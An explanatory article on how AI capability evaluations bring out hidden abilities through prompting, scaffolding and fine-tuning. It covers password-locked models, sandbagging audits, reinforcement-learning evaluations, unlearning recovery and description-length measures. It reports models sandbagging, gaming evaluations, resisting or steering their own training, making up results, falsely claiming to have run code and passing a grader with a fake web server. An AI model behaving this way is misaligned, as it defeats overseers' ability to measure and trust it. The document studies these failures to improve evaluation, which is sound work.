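# API access and fine-tuning access in capability evaluation: what a model can be made to do, and how hard users will find it

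## What a model interface allows and what fine-tuning adds

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Developers, governments and independent testers run these evaluations to judge whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, and what precautions it needs before release. Most of the models tested are language models, which take in text and reply with text. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on these tests, uses "evaluation" to mean the whole measuring process, including the test conditions, tasks, grading and reporting. One of those conditions is the tester's access to the model. Some testers can only send it questions and read the answers, while others can also train it further, which is called fine-tuning. The same model can score quite differently with the two kinds of access, and the scores are relevant to different decisions.

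### Weights, prompts and training

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that the developer sets by training. At first, this means having the model predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so many developers keep them on their own servers and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send text to the model and receive text back. For example, a homework website might use an API to send pupils' chemistry questions to a model and display the replies. The website's owner never holds the weights and cannot change them.

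In a hypothetical case, a model takes a school chemistry exam with 40 written questions, such as "balance the equation for burning propane". It gets 6 right when a user types the questions in, but 34 when each question is laid out as a half-filled worksheet table, perhaps because its training text contained thousands of such worksheets. Hardly any user would think of using that layout.

Prompting changes the model's input and leaves its weights unchanged. The user can add instructions, show the model a few solved examples or, here, draw the table.

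Repeated sampling means asking a model the same question many times. A model's output is usually partly random, so the same question can produce different answers. If a single try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a question that the model gets right 5% of the time, 20 tries have about a 64% chance of producing at least one right answer. Somebody still has to recognise the right answer, which is easy for a balanced equation, where one can count the atoms on each side, but requires a chemist for an essay on reaction mechanisms.

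Tools include a calculator, a web browser or a command line, and scaffolding is the program that connects the model to them. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual loop. The scaffolding sends the model a goal and a list of possible actions. The model writes some reasoning and names its next action. The scaffolding carries out that action, adds the outcome to the prompt and sends the prompt back to the model for the next step. In the exam, the scaffolding could count the atoms in a proposed equation and return the mismatch so the model can try again.

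The effect of the surrounding software varies from model to model. In *RoboARCade* (2026), a benchmark of robot control in a simulator, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 completed 36.8% of the subtasks through a minimal interface of camera and depth images, at a reported cost of about $33, and 43.6% through another interface, at about $56. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra performed about the same through both (48.3% and 49.8%). Both comparisons left the model's weights unchanged.

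Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies questions with good answers and adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. The AI safety researcher Sam Marks writes in *Sam Marks's Shortform* that the aim is typically to get a certain type of response to certain user queries. For the exam, 200 solved questions from other exams would be enough. Reinforcement learning doesn't need example answers. The model makes its own attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. The grader could be the atom-counting program, which helps only if the model sometimes gets an equation right. It could also be a system built on people's judgements of which of two replies is better, in which case the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) lists supervised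 fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback as the company's traditional methods, so every customer of a model trained this way is already using a fine-tuned one. Models also learn to refuse requests through this kind of training.

A little fine-tuning can noticeably change a model's score. In April 2026 METR, which studies how to test AI models for dangerous abilities, reported an experiment with four reasoning models (models that write out their working before they answer). It fine-tuned them on small sets of examples in which the written reasoning follows instructions. On tasks unlike the training examples, the average rate at which the models' reasoning followed instructions roughly tripled, from 2.9% to 8.8%, though it was still low.

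### What a wrong answer can mean

Suppose an evaluator with API access types in the chemistry exam and the model scores 6 out of 40. The model may be unable to do chemistry, but the low score could have other causes. The model may have refused some questions about acids because they resembled requests it was trained to turn down. A filter, a separate program that screens the model's inputs and outputs, may have blocked answers before they reached the evaluator. The prompt may also have been poor. In *34 - AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (Filan, 2024), METR's founder, Beth Barnes, says that a model can seem "much dumber" just because the tester uses a different text format from the one in its training. Faulty test software can also lower the score.

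Some of these causes are easy to spot. A refusal often comes in plain words, and a filter may return an error message. But Barnes pointed out in *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview, that developers have trained models to decline certain tasks or to claim they can't do them, whether or not they can. She later told Filan she found it plausible that GPT-4 did worse on tasks that looked unsavoury, without openly refusing. The evaluator would then see only a bad answer, just as if the model lacked the ability.

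More prompting can show that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one. If the evaluator tries the worksheet table and the model gets 34 right, the model has the ability, provided that the exam and its answers were not in the training text. If ten more phrasings fail, an untried one might still work, and the wrong answers give little hint of how close the next attempt might come. An evaluator who stops before trying the table will publish a score of 6 for a model that can get 34. Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it has, so this error is called under-elicitation.

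An evaluator who can fine-tune the model no longer has to guess the right prompt. Training on the 200 solved questions adjusts the weights to make right answers more likely in the ordinary format. If the score on unseen questions then rises from 6 to 33, ignorance of chemistry was a bad explanation for the 6. Researchers check this reasoning on password-locked models, which they train to perform well only when the prompt contains a secret string. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning as a strong method that recovers the hidden ability from a small number of correct demonstrations. Fine-tuning does not affect a filter, however, because the filter is not part of the model.

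A weakness of fine-tuning is that it can teach a model new abilities as well as reveal existing ones. Two hundred solved questions are too few to teach a chemistry course, but two hundred thousand might be enough, so a jump in performance after that much training is little evidence of what the model could do beforehand. Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the evaluation. If the worry is that somebody else might carry out the same training, an ability the model gains from it is as relevant as one it already had.

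A failure after fine-tuning is better evidence of inability than a failure after prompting, but it is not proof, because the training examples may have been too few or badly chosen. Barnes told Filan she would be more reassured if a model could not learn, even with training, to match a set of examples of a skill that the task clearly requires. She said such cases are hard to find because models given a reasonably large set of examples mostly end up doing about as well as people. She did not think the field had good evidence of upper bounds on what models can do.

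### The most a model can do, and how hard it is to get

An evaluator may want to measure either of two quantities. The first, the capability ceiling, is the best performance anyone can reach with a stated amount of elicitation, including fine-tuning. The definition needs a stated amount because more training data or computing may always raise the score further. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, Barnes proposed setting this amount as a budget. The auditor receives the model, spends a fixed sum on improving it and adding tools, and judges the result. For the chemistry model, the ceiling might be "about 34 out of 40, with 200 training examples and an afternoon of computing".

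Elicitation difficulty is the skill, time, attempts and money that a given kind of user needs to obtain the behaviour through the available interface. For the exam, an evaluator could give 100 pupils an hour with the ordinary chat window and count how many get 30 or more questions right. Perhaps two would, after finding the worksheet table by chance. A pupil who had read about the table online would need a minute. So the difficulty differs between users, and it can fall sharply and quickly when a trick spreads, without any change to the weights.

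A low ceiling makes the difficulty irrelevant, at least for users with no more resources than the evaluator. If no reasonable amount of training gets the model past 10 out of 40, no pupil will do it with a clever prompt. But users may find a high ceiling either easy or hard to reach. A school that wants to know whether its pupils will cheat through the chat window should care mostly about difficulty, while a publisher who wants to know whether a rival could build an exam-solving product from the weights should care about the ceiling. Kinniment and colleagues have a similar worry to the publisher's, but about security. They want a danger threshold that remains meaningful if the weights are stolen or leaked and malicious people can fine-tune the model themselves.

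When an expert tests a model through the API, their best score is a lower bound on what the model can be made to do, and nobody knows how far it falls below the true limit. The score also understates how hard most users will find it to get the same result, because an expert with weeks to spend on prompts and scaffolding is much better at this than they are.

### The GPT-4 tests of 2023

This problem came to public attention in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. OpenAI had given early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, later became METR. The team wanted to know whether GPT-4 could replicate autonomously, by which they meant making money, using it to get computing power, installing copies of itself on new machines and changing its approach when a plan fails, all without human help.

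According to the *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's safety document for the model, ARC ran GPT-4 in a simple loop in which it could execute code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC found it ineffective at replicating. However, OpenAI noted that ARC could not fine-tune the model and never had the final version, which had a longer context (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) and in some cases solved problems better. When GPT-4 went on sale, OpenAI said ARC would still have to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning "before a reliable judgement" of the model's risky abilities was possible.

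ARC Evals posted its own account, *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (METR, 2023), on 17 March. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, Barnes, who led the team, explained how they had tried to make up for the missing access, and called some of their workarounds "hacks". They looked for mistakes they thought fine-tuning would remove, then corrected them by hand to see whether anything else would stop the model. Sometimes a person picked the most promising of several outputs or edited out a hallucination (a statement the model had made up). They also had no good browsing tool, so a person operated the browser, clicking where the model's output indicated.

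If a model still fails after a helper has repaired its most fixable faults, it is probably some way from success. Barnes told Filan that whenever the team patched one of GPT-4's faults, the model failed somewhere else. Filan suggested reading this as a soft upper bound, and she agreed. But the bound depends on the testers' guesses about what training can repair. One of those guesses held up well. Early GPT-4 often referred to text that was not in its prompt, the team judged this easy to train away, and by 2024 the problem had largely gone. Barnes said the team was "very limited by not having fine-tuning", and she acknowledged that the exercise assumed OpenAI had already fine-tuned the model sensibly and left no very easy improvement to be made.

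The full report by Kinniment and colleagues, published in December 2023, covers four agents (models plus scaffolding) built from an early GPT-4, the version that OpenAI released on 14 March, and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Testing the released version met one of OpenAI's two conditions, but there was still no fine-tuning. Each agent attempted 12 tasks, from finding a password in a file system to extending the amount of text that another language model can handle. The testers chose tasks that they believed to be easier than replication. This time people mostly did not intervene, though they did set refusals aside because the aim was to measure the agents' ability, not their inclination. In one run, on a simulated phishing task, the agent refused ten times, which was about 6% of its actions.

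All four agents found the password. The table of results shows full success in 9 of the 48 runs, all on the four easiest tasks. In the failures, agents repeated the same failing command, made up results or misread error messages. Kinniment and colleagues thought that small changes in fine-tuning or scaffolding might affect the repetitive loops, so a run that ends in a loop is rather weak evidence of the most a model can do.

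They drew two conclusions from these runs, one about what a model can be made to do and one about how hard users will find it. The first was that the results "do not upper-bound the risk from a particular model", and that fine-tuning could produce substantially more competent agents. The second was that casual users of these versions, without access to fine-tuning, were "highly unlikely" to come close to autonomous replication. The second conclusion is an inference, since no casual user took part, but it seems fair. The testers had more skill than a casual user and had removed the refusals that such a user would meet, and they still got nowhere near autonomous replication. The inference does not extend to a determined group with months to work on the problem.

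In the same report, the released GPT-4, which OpenAI had fine-tuned further for helpfulness and harmlessness, completed a few more tasks than the early version, although nobody had trained it for replication. Kinniment and colleagues rightly present this only as a possible example of what training can do, because the early version also had a shorter context, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of training from that of context length.

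Later experience gave the 2023 verdict some support. The team had forecast how far the public would outdo it in drawing new abilities out of GPT-4, and Barnes told Filan that the surprises were at the low end of those forecasts. But the public was also working mostly through prompts and scaffolding, so this is better evidence of how hard it is to draw out new abilities than of the most the model can be made to do. The larger gains Barnes had seen came from OpenAI's continued training of the model. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that OpenAI's test of a successor had no successes in 100 trials on replication tasks, though the model completed individual steps in most of them. A few runs passed the automatic grader, but people who read them found that the model had, for example, started a web server of the right form with no language model behind it.

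*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* later described METR's 2023 tests of GPT-4 and Claude as "informal pilots" that nobody should call audits. The team had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation, and nobody formally expected its findings to affect the release. In October 2025 and March 2026, METR published outside reviews of Anthropic's sabotage risk reports.

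## How fine-tuning brings out ability that prompting misses

When METR tested GPT-4 in 2023, it had to guess which of the model's faults further training would remove. An evaluator with fine-tuning access can do the training and find out. There are good theoretical reasons to expect fine-tuning to reveal more than prompting, and since 2024 several groups have tested this on models whose hidden abilities they knew in advance.

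### Why training is stronger evidence than asking

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on questions paired with good answers. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the trainer calculates a loss, a number that is large when the words of the good answer had low probability. The trainer then uses calculus to find which way to move each weight to reduce the loss, and moves them all a little in that direction. The trainer repeats this for every example, often several times. The evaluator then tests the model on questions that were not in the training set, so that memorised answers don't raise its score.

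An evaluator who only types in questions learns much less from each one. Suppose the chemistry model from the invented exam gives the right equation a probability of 3% and some wrong equation a probability of 60%. The evaluator will usually see the wrong equation, and can't tell 3% from zero without sampling many times. The loss differs between the two cases, and training can raise the 3% until the right equation is the most likely output.

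The evaluator does not need to know why the model is doing badly in order to fine-tune it. The task may have an unfamiliar layout, or the model may write like a careless pupil or have been trained earlier to avoid the subject. Each of these makes good answers less probable, which raises the loss on them. Training to reduce that loss works against whichever cause is present.

### What each kind of evaluation has to assume

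A model that does badly on purpose is harder to evaluate. In *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger asked what an evaluator must assume about such a model before trusting the results. He separated capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do a task if it tried, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it would try. Fine-tuning mainly helps with capability evaluations, because training a model to do something reveals little about what it would have done without the training.

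In the simplest evaluation, the evaluator gives the model a set of questions, such as a school-leaving exam, without fine-tuning it on the task, and counts the right answers. Hubinger wrote that this assumes "no evaluation gaming", meaning that the model is not choosing its answers to mislead the evaluator. Nothing in the procedure penalises a wrong answer, so a model that recognised the test could deliberately give wrong answers. He expected advanced models to be better at recognising tests than testers at disguising them, and he advised against building such evaluations into regulation.

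In an evaluation with reinforcement learning, the evaluator first trains the model on the task by rewarding its successful attempts. In Hubinger's example, the evaluator trains a model in a sealed test environment to set up cloud computers that train other models, then measures how often it succeeds. This suits tasks where people can recognise a good result but cannot produce one for the model to copy. If the model attempts the task but deliberately fails, training should correct this. The method assumes "no exploration hacking", meaning that the model does not resist reinforcement learning by never trying the rewarded behaviour, which would leave the trainer with nothing to reward.

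Hubinger thought the most trustworthy of these evaluations was one that uses supervised data drawn from the same distribution as the test. The evaluator randomly divides a set of questions with answers into a training part and a test part, then trains the model on the first and tests it on the second. The training examples already contain the right behaviour, so it doesn't matter whether the model would have tried it. The method still depends on an assumption of "no gradient hacking", which means that the model cannot steer the changes that training makes to its own weights. Hubinger thought steering them would take such detailed knowledge of the training process that evaluators could probably trust these tests until models were well beyond human ability, except for models with direct access to their own weights.

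This argument is about hypothetical models, but the same ranking makes sense for a model that isn't trying to deceive anyone. Reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds by luck. Supervised training avoids that requirement, but someone has to write good example answers, and for the most advanced abilities there may be nobody who can.

### Exhibiting, possessing and hiding an ability

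To find out how well fine-tuning works in practice, researchers need models that have an ability but don't show it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, after first defining what it means for a model to have an ability.

A system *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not supply the ability. For example, if the task is translating single words from French to English, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not. A capability is *hidden* from a person if the model possesses it but the person knows no prompt that brings it out. An ability can therefore be hidden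 from an auditor but not from the developer. The chemistry model possesses the ability to pass its exam, but that ability is hidden from any pupil who doesn't know about the worksheet table.

By Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, a model "possesses" a capability only if prompts can elicit it. They point out that this leaves out capabilities that fine-tuning could easily elicit, and that users with the weights or fine-tuning access could exploit. A model can therefore lack a dangerous capability by this definition and still have a high capability ceiling. The definition suits a closed model that customers can only prompt, but it is too narrow for an open-weight model, which anyone can fine-tune.

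### Locking an ability behind a password

Natural examples of hidden abilities are hard to study because few people have found any. Greenblatt and colleagues made their own by locking models behind a password. The training data for the lock has two parts:

- a problem *x*, followed by a weak model's answer to *x*
- password + *x* + password, followed by a strong model's answer to *x*

For most tasks, the researchers got the strong answers by fine-tuning a base model to do the task as well as possible. They later locked the same base model, which guarantees that the locked model can produce those answers. The weak answers came from a less able model, which the researchers had first trained to make a real attempt at the task. The locked model does poorly by default, and the researchers can measure its hidden ability by typing the password.

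Four of the tasks used models with about 7 billion parameters (another word for weights), which is small by commercial standards.

| Task | Locked model | Problems | Source of good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Deepseek-7B-Coder | 3,837 | GPT-4 |
| Solving maths problems | Deepseek-7B-Math | 12,500 | GPT-4 |
| Explaining the mistake in a piece of code | Deepseek-7B-Coder | 3,726 | Reference explanations |
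| Answering multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | Mistral-7B | 15,439 | Answer key |

The fifth task was a toy one, applying a sequence of simple functions to four digits. It used transformers (the usual design for language models) with only 18 million parameters, small enough for the researchers to train locked models from scratch and check whether a lock goes deeper when it is there from the start.

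The researchers then tried to unlock each model by fine-tuning, without using the password. A convenient measure of success is the share of the gap recovered:

share recovered = (score after fine-tuning − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

Suppose a password-locked model solves 20% of problems without the password, 60% with it, and 54% without it after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning has recovered 34 of the 40 missing percentage points, or 85%. The experimenters can calculate this only because they know the model solves 60% with the password. An evaluator testing an ordinary model would see the rise from 20% to 54% but couldn't tell whether the model was capable of more.

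On the tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Greenblatt and colleagues report that training on 512 examples was not much better than training on 4. Recovering performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, took a few hundred examples. They suggest this is because a whole program or worked solution contains more information than a multiple-choice answer and is harder for the model to memorise.

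The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the number. When they came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama-7B but often stayed far below their own level with the password, however many demonstrations they received. On the task of explaining mistakes, even the good demonstrations left a large gap, which closed when the researchers trained on answers from the strong model. Fine-tuning, like prompting, can therefore fail to bring out a model's full ability. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, in which the company fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

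Training on part of a task usually unlocked the rest. Examples from one area of maths restored performance in the others, and training in one area often unlocked another even when the two had different passwords. But training on a subject the lock had never covered was not very effective.

Reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, was less dependable. In one version, the model produced 640 answers, the researchers trained it on the best 64, and they repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance on the two coding tasks when the locked model's default answers were occasionally right. Results were worse on maths, where the weak model was very bad and there were few correct answers to reward. A model locked to output random text never improved. These models started from too low a level, rather than resisting the training, and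 the same could easily happen in a real evaluation of a difficult skill.

The main doubt is whether real hidden abilities resemble password locks. A lock is a simple rule (if there is no password, write badly), and training may remove a simple rule more easily than a complex set of causes. The researchers had also trained the strong behaviour into the models shortly before hiding it, which may have made it unusually easy to recover. The toy task gives some idea of the size of this effect, since models locked from scratch needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked by fine-tuning, though still little overall.

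*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) tested ordinary password-locked models and a kind more resistant to unlocking. Prompting was enough to bring out the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning brought out the more resistant models' ability to write code. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* describes how to build such a model. The developer further trains a password-locked model so that its internal activity, as well as its output, is different when the password is missing. This is meant to make the lock harder to undo.

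### The auditing game

The researchers in these experiments knew that their models were locked, but a real evaluator doesn't know whether there is anything to unlock. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested whether an evaluator could tell if a model was sandbagging, which means concealing its true capabilities.

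A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to say which were sandbagging and on which tests. The red team had trained two, Cedar and Oak, to imitate a much smaller model unless the prompt contained a trigger. Cedar did this on many kinds of task, Oak only on hacking puzzles. Oak's trigger was two-space indentation, instead of the usual four, in the text describing its tools, which an evaluator would probably not think to try. The other three models were not sandbagging, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as piling up double negatives, to attract suspicion. The third was a small model padded with extra layers that did nothing.

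In the first phase, the blue team could read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but could not train them. After 160 person-hours, it had classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the other two. The team based most of its predictions on suspicious jumps in score when it changed the prompt. But the honest models' scores also jumped, even with irrelevant prompts such as Bible verses, while Cedar's hardly changed.

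In the second phase, the blue team had 80 more person-hours and was allowed to fine-tune the models. It trained Cedar repeatedly on one worked solution by a stronger model and kept the version that scored highest on the test, which probably makes the method look slightly better than it is. Cedar scored higher than it had with the password, and the team's confidence that Cedar was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%. The team ran out of time to do the same for Oak on the hacking puzzles. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

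Even so, the blue team got only two out of five right. Lack of time probably explains the mistakes on Oak and the padded model, which the team never trained. The third mistake happened because training sometimes improved honest models too. One of them gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, so the team continued to suspect it. Such gains make it harder to show that a model was sandbagging, but they are much less of a problem for measuring the capability ceiling, because the score after training counts towards the ceiling whatever caused the rise. Taylor and colleagues similarly recommend that developers concentrate for now on removing possible sandbagging by training on the task itself.

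The game's results also qualify the earlier finding that unlocking a model's ability on one task unlocks it on others. Training Cedar on science questions improved its performance on the hacking puzzles, but training Oak on other tasks had almost no effect on its puzzle performance. Training the models to stop refusing requests brought out no hidden performance, although this had worked in previous studies. It seems unwise to assume that fine-tuning a model on one task shows what it can do on another.

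The final game had only two sandbagging models, both made from the same base model, and every task had a clear right answer. Taylor and colleagues warn that nobody may be able to write good demonstrations for open-ended work such as research. Training a reasoning model on another model's solutions could also disrupt its distinctive way of working through problems. Prompting has neither problem, so an evaluator of a modern reasoning model would be wise to try both prompting and fine-tuning and keep the higher score.

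### Whether fine-tuning predicts what unseen prompts will reach

Many closed models will only ever be used through prompts. An evaluator of such a model would like to know how well it could perform with the best possible prompt, including one that nobody has thought of yet. Fine-tuning might give an estimate, because it tests the model with a stronger method than its users are expected to have.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, using models that had been through unlearning, training meant to remove a body of knowledge. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, aiming to remove hazardous biology, and saved the model at eight stages of each. Adding one publicly released model gave them 65 models. They then compared five prompt-based ways of recovering the knowledge with six that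 altered the model itself, including fine-tuning, and scored the results on a multiple-choice test.

Prompting and altering the model could give very different results. The original model answered 70% of the questions correctly. The most successful unlearning method, by the researchers' combined score, lowered this to 26%, about what guessing would give. The best prompt-based method raised it only to 28%, while the best alteration of the model raised it to 66%, so someone with only the prompt results would have concluded that unlearning had removed the knowledge.

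Across the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning methods matched or beat the best prompt-based result 64 times. The researchers also tried a private set of prompts from UK AISI, which most of the team had never seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65. So the score after fine-tuning usually errs on the high side as an estimate of what an unseen prompt could reach, but it isn't a guaranteed upper limit. On the original model, before any unlearning, for example, the best prompt-based method scored 75%, compared with 71% for the best method that altered the model.

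A cautious estimate can also be far from accurate, as the 66% and 28% show. Che and colleagues found that gentler interventions, such as fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia text, tracked the success of prompts more closely. When they predicted the worst prompt-based result from other test results, adding information from altered models raised the correlation between predicted and actual values from 0.77 to 0.83, a useful but modest gain. All 65 models descend from one 8-billion-parameter model, and most are successive stages of the same eight training runs, so they amount to far fewer than 65 independent tests.

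### Revealing an ability or teaching one

The strongest fine-tuning in the unlearning experiments used biology papers, so the models may simply have learned the biology again. Any score that rises after training could likewise reflect new learning. This clearly happened in the auditing game, where training on one winning game of noughts and crosses took most models close to a perfect score. Their opponent always made the same moves, so a model could win every time by repeating the game it had seen. The higher scores therefore reflect what the training taught the models and don't measure how well they could play before.

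Password-locked models partly answer the worry that fine-tuning teaches new ability, because the experimenters know the ability was already there. Experimenters can also detect teaching when the gain from fine-tuning is more than 100% of the gain from the password. On the hacking puzzles, Oak gained about 35 points from fine-tuning but only 13 from its password, or about 270%, so most of the gain must have come from something other than removing the lock. An ordinary model has no password to compare against, so the evaluator needs some other sign of teaching.

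One such sign is how much the model had to learn. Bringing out an ability the model already has should take only a little information, less than teaching it a new one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a quantity that anyone with the training records can calculate.

Before each training step, the calculation puts a price on how surprising the correct answer is to the model. If the model gives the answer probability *p*, the price is −log₂ *p* bits. An answer with probability 1/4 costs 2 bits, one with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit, and a certainty costs nothing. The sum of these prices over the first pass through *n* examples is the minimum description length:

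MDL = Σ −log₂ *p*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, θᵢ₋₁)

Here *xᵢ* is the *i*-th question, *yᵢ* is its correct answer and θᵢ₋₁ stands for the weights just before the model trains on that question. When training is over, the evaluator measures the average price per question on new questions, *L*test(θ\*), where θ\* stands for the final weights. The excess description length (EDL) is the difference:

EDL = MDL − *n* · *L*test(θ\*)

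The subtracted term is the total surprisal the finished model would have on the same number of questions. The difference is the surprisal that training has permanently removed, which measures how much useful information has gone into the weights.

Two hypothetical models train on 200 four-option questions. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 2 bits per question, and finish at 0.3 bits, so their final scores are about the same. The first model's loss is 2 bits on each of the first 5 questions and 0.3 on the other 195. Its MDL, the total loss over all 200 questions, is 68.5 bits. Its EDL is 8.5 bits, which is the MDL minus the 60 bits that 200 questions would take at the final loss. The second model improves steadily and averages 1.15 bits per question, so its MDL is 230 bits and its EDL is 170 bits, 20 times the first model's. The first model probably knew the subject already and only had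 to learn what kind of answer was wanted, while the second had to learn the subject itself.

If the answers in the training data are random, the expected EDL is zero. The model may memorise them, but this makes it no better at new questions. So an EDL well above zero means the model has learned something that helps it answer new questions.

This also helps explain how one demonstration can unlock a model. A password-locked model can answer in roughly two ways, like the strong model or like the weak one. One good solution shows it which to use, and it already has everything else it needs. Donoway and colleagues point out more generally that a single example can at once rule out many possible ways of doing a task. In their example, "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct replies to "What is 2 + 2?" A model that can add needs only one example to learn which kind of reply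 the questioner wants.

When training reveals an ability, the EDL per example should fall steadily as the training set grows, because later examples add little. When training teaches an ability, the EDL per example can rise at first, because the model must see many parts of the subject before it becomes generally competent. Donoway and colleagues report both patterns in experiments on arithmetic and reasoning, with models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. They also turned a teaching task into a revealing one by first teaching a model multiplication in a different notation, which cut the information it later needed by a factor of about 10 to 100. That experiment is the best evidence for the theory, because the researchers created the hidden ability themselves and the EDL changed as predicted.

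The empirical companion, *Bits That Count* (2026), reports that when a model already has an ability, a few bits in a single example can often bring out a large part of its maximum performance. An earlier study, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), limited how many weights training could change. Adjusting as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights could recover up to half of the performance gap, and a change that small can hardly contain a new skill.

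The measure depends on the training method, so two evaluators with different settings can get different numbers for the same model. It covers only supervised fine-tuning so far. Learning the answer format also counts as information, which can hide the pattern unless the evaluator counts only the information in the answer itself. No fixed number of bits separates revealing an ability from teaching it, and many real cases will be mixtures, in which a model knows half a subject and learns the rest.

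How much a model learns during fine-tuning is useful for a risk assessment even without a sharp boundary between revealing an ability and teaching one. Donoway and colleagues observe that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent ability, whereas teaching a new one is harder because it takes more information. An evaluator could show this by reporting scores after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 examples instead of only a final score. In the unlearning experiments, Che and colleagues used at most 128 examples, and for six of the eight methods a single training step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. Recovery that fast looks much more like revealing an ability than teaching one, even though the training text was about biology.

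Heavy training can also destroy the evidence of how a model behaved before. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained models on examples of an unwanted behaviour while allowing only a fraction of the trainable weights to change. One of the models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sometimes falsely claims to have run code, though ordinary test prompts showed no sign of this. When 5% of the trainable weights could change, its level of false claims was 64% of the level it reached when all of them could. For two other behaviours that an extensive search had never found in this model, lashing out angrily and recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero. When all the trainable weights could change, the model learned all three behaviours and the difference disappeared.

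The models were plainly capable of these behaviours, so it is still unknown whether the method would separate hidden skills from missing ones. Kane and colleagues also have not compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. But their result suggests running a light fine-tune before a heavy one. The heavy fine-tune gives a better estimate of the model's maximum ability, and the light one better shows how much of that ability the model already had.

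## Measuring capability without fine-tuning access

Many outside evaluators cannot run even a light fine-tune because the developer gives them only API access. They can still get closer to the model's capability ceiling than a plain test would by removing causes of failure unrelated to ability, then reading the remaining failures and estimating which of them training would have fixed. METR has done both, and is fairly open in its reports about what it could not find out.

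### What each substitute removes

Using a helpful-only model removes refusals, so the chemistry evaluator no longer has to wonder whether a wrong answer about acids was a way of declining the question. The less obvious underperformance that Barnes suspected in GPT-4 should go too, if safety training caused it. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a helpful-only variant's score on a test of how well a model can plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. The variant beat Claude Opus 5 and fell a little short of Claude Mythos 5.1. The public version might have scored badly just by refusing. But a helpful-only variant has different weights from the public model, and it may have missed some training that made the public model better.

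Switching off the filters removes failures that happen outside the model, such as when a filter stops an agent halfway through a long task that it was doing well. Anthropic tested how Opus 5.5 behaves as an agent without the additional safeguards used in production. An evaluator may need a helpful-only model with the filters off, because a filter can still block a helpful-only model and an unfiltered model can still refuse.

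Access to a model's written reasoning helps an evaluator see why the model failed, though it doesn't fix the failure. Developers often hide this text from customers or show only a summary. The full text may show that the model misread the question, or that it gave up when it could have continued. METR (2026) had the raw reasoning when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and observed the model reasoning about the test environment. Such evidence is useful only if the model writes down what drives its behaviour. METR thought it a good sign that OpenAI had refrained from training against the written reasoning, since such training could lead a model to conceal its intentions. An evaluator with API access has to rely on the developer's word about whether it trained the model this way.

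Better tools and scaffolding remove failures caused by clumsy software, such as a browser that garbles a page or a program that cuts off the end of the instructions. In 2024 METR found that two open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than its own very simple agent running on the same model. METR concluded that slightly different prompting or scaffolding can easily worsen performance by accident. The developer usually knows best which tool format its model was trained on. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up Codex, its coding scaffold.

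More attempts reduce the effect of bad luck, which matters a lot on long tasks. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, one wrong step ruins it, and the model gets each step right 90% of the time. It will finish about 12% of its runs. If it proposes several actions at each step and a good selector raises the rate to 98%, it will finish about 67%. One of METR's 2024 agents generated eight possible actions at each step, and a separate model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them. This doesn't help when none of the eight actions is right, or when the selector can't identify the right one.

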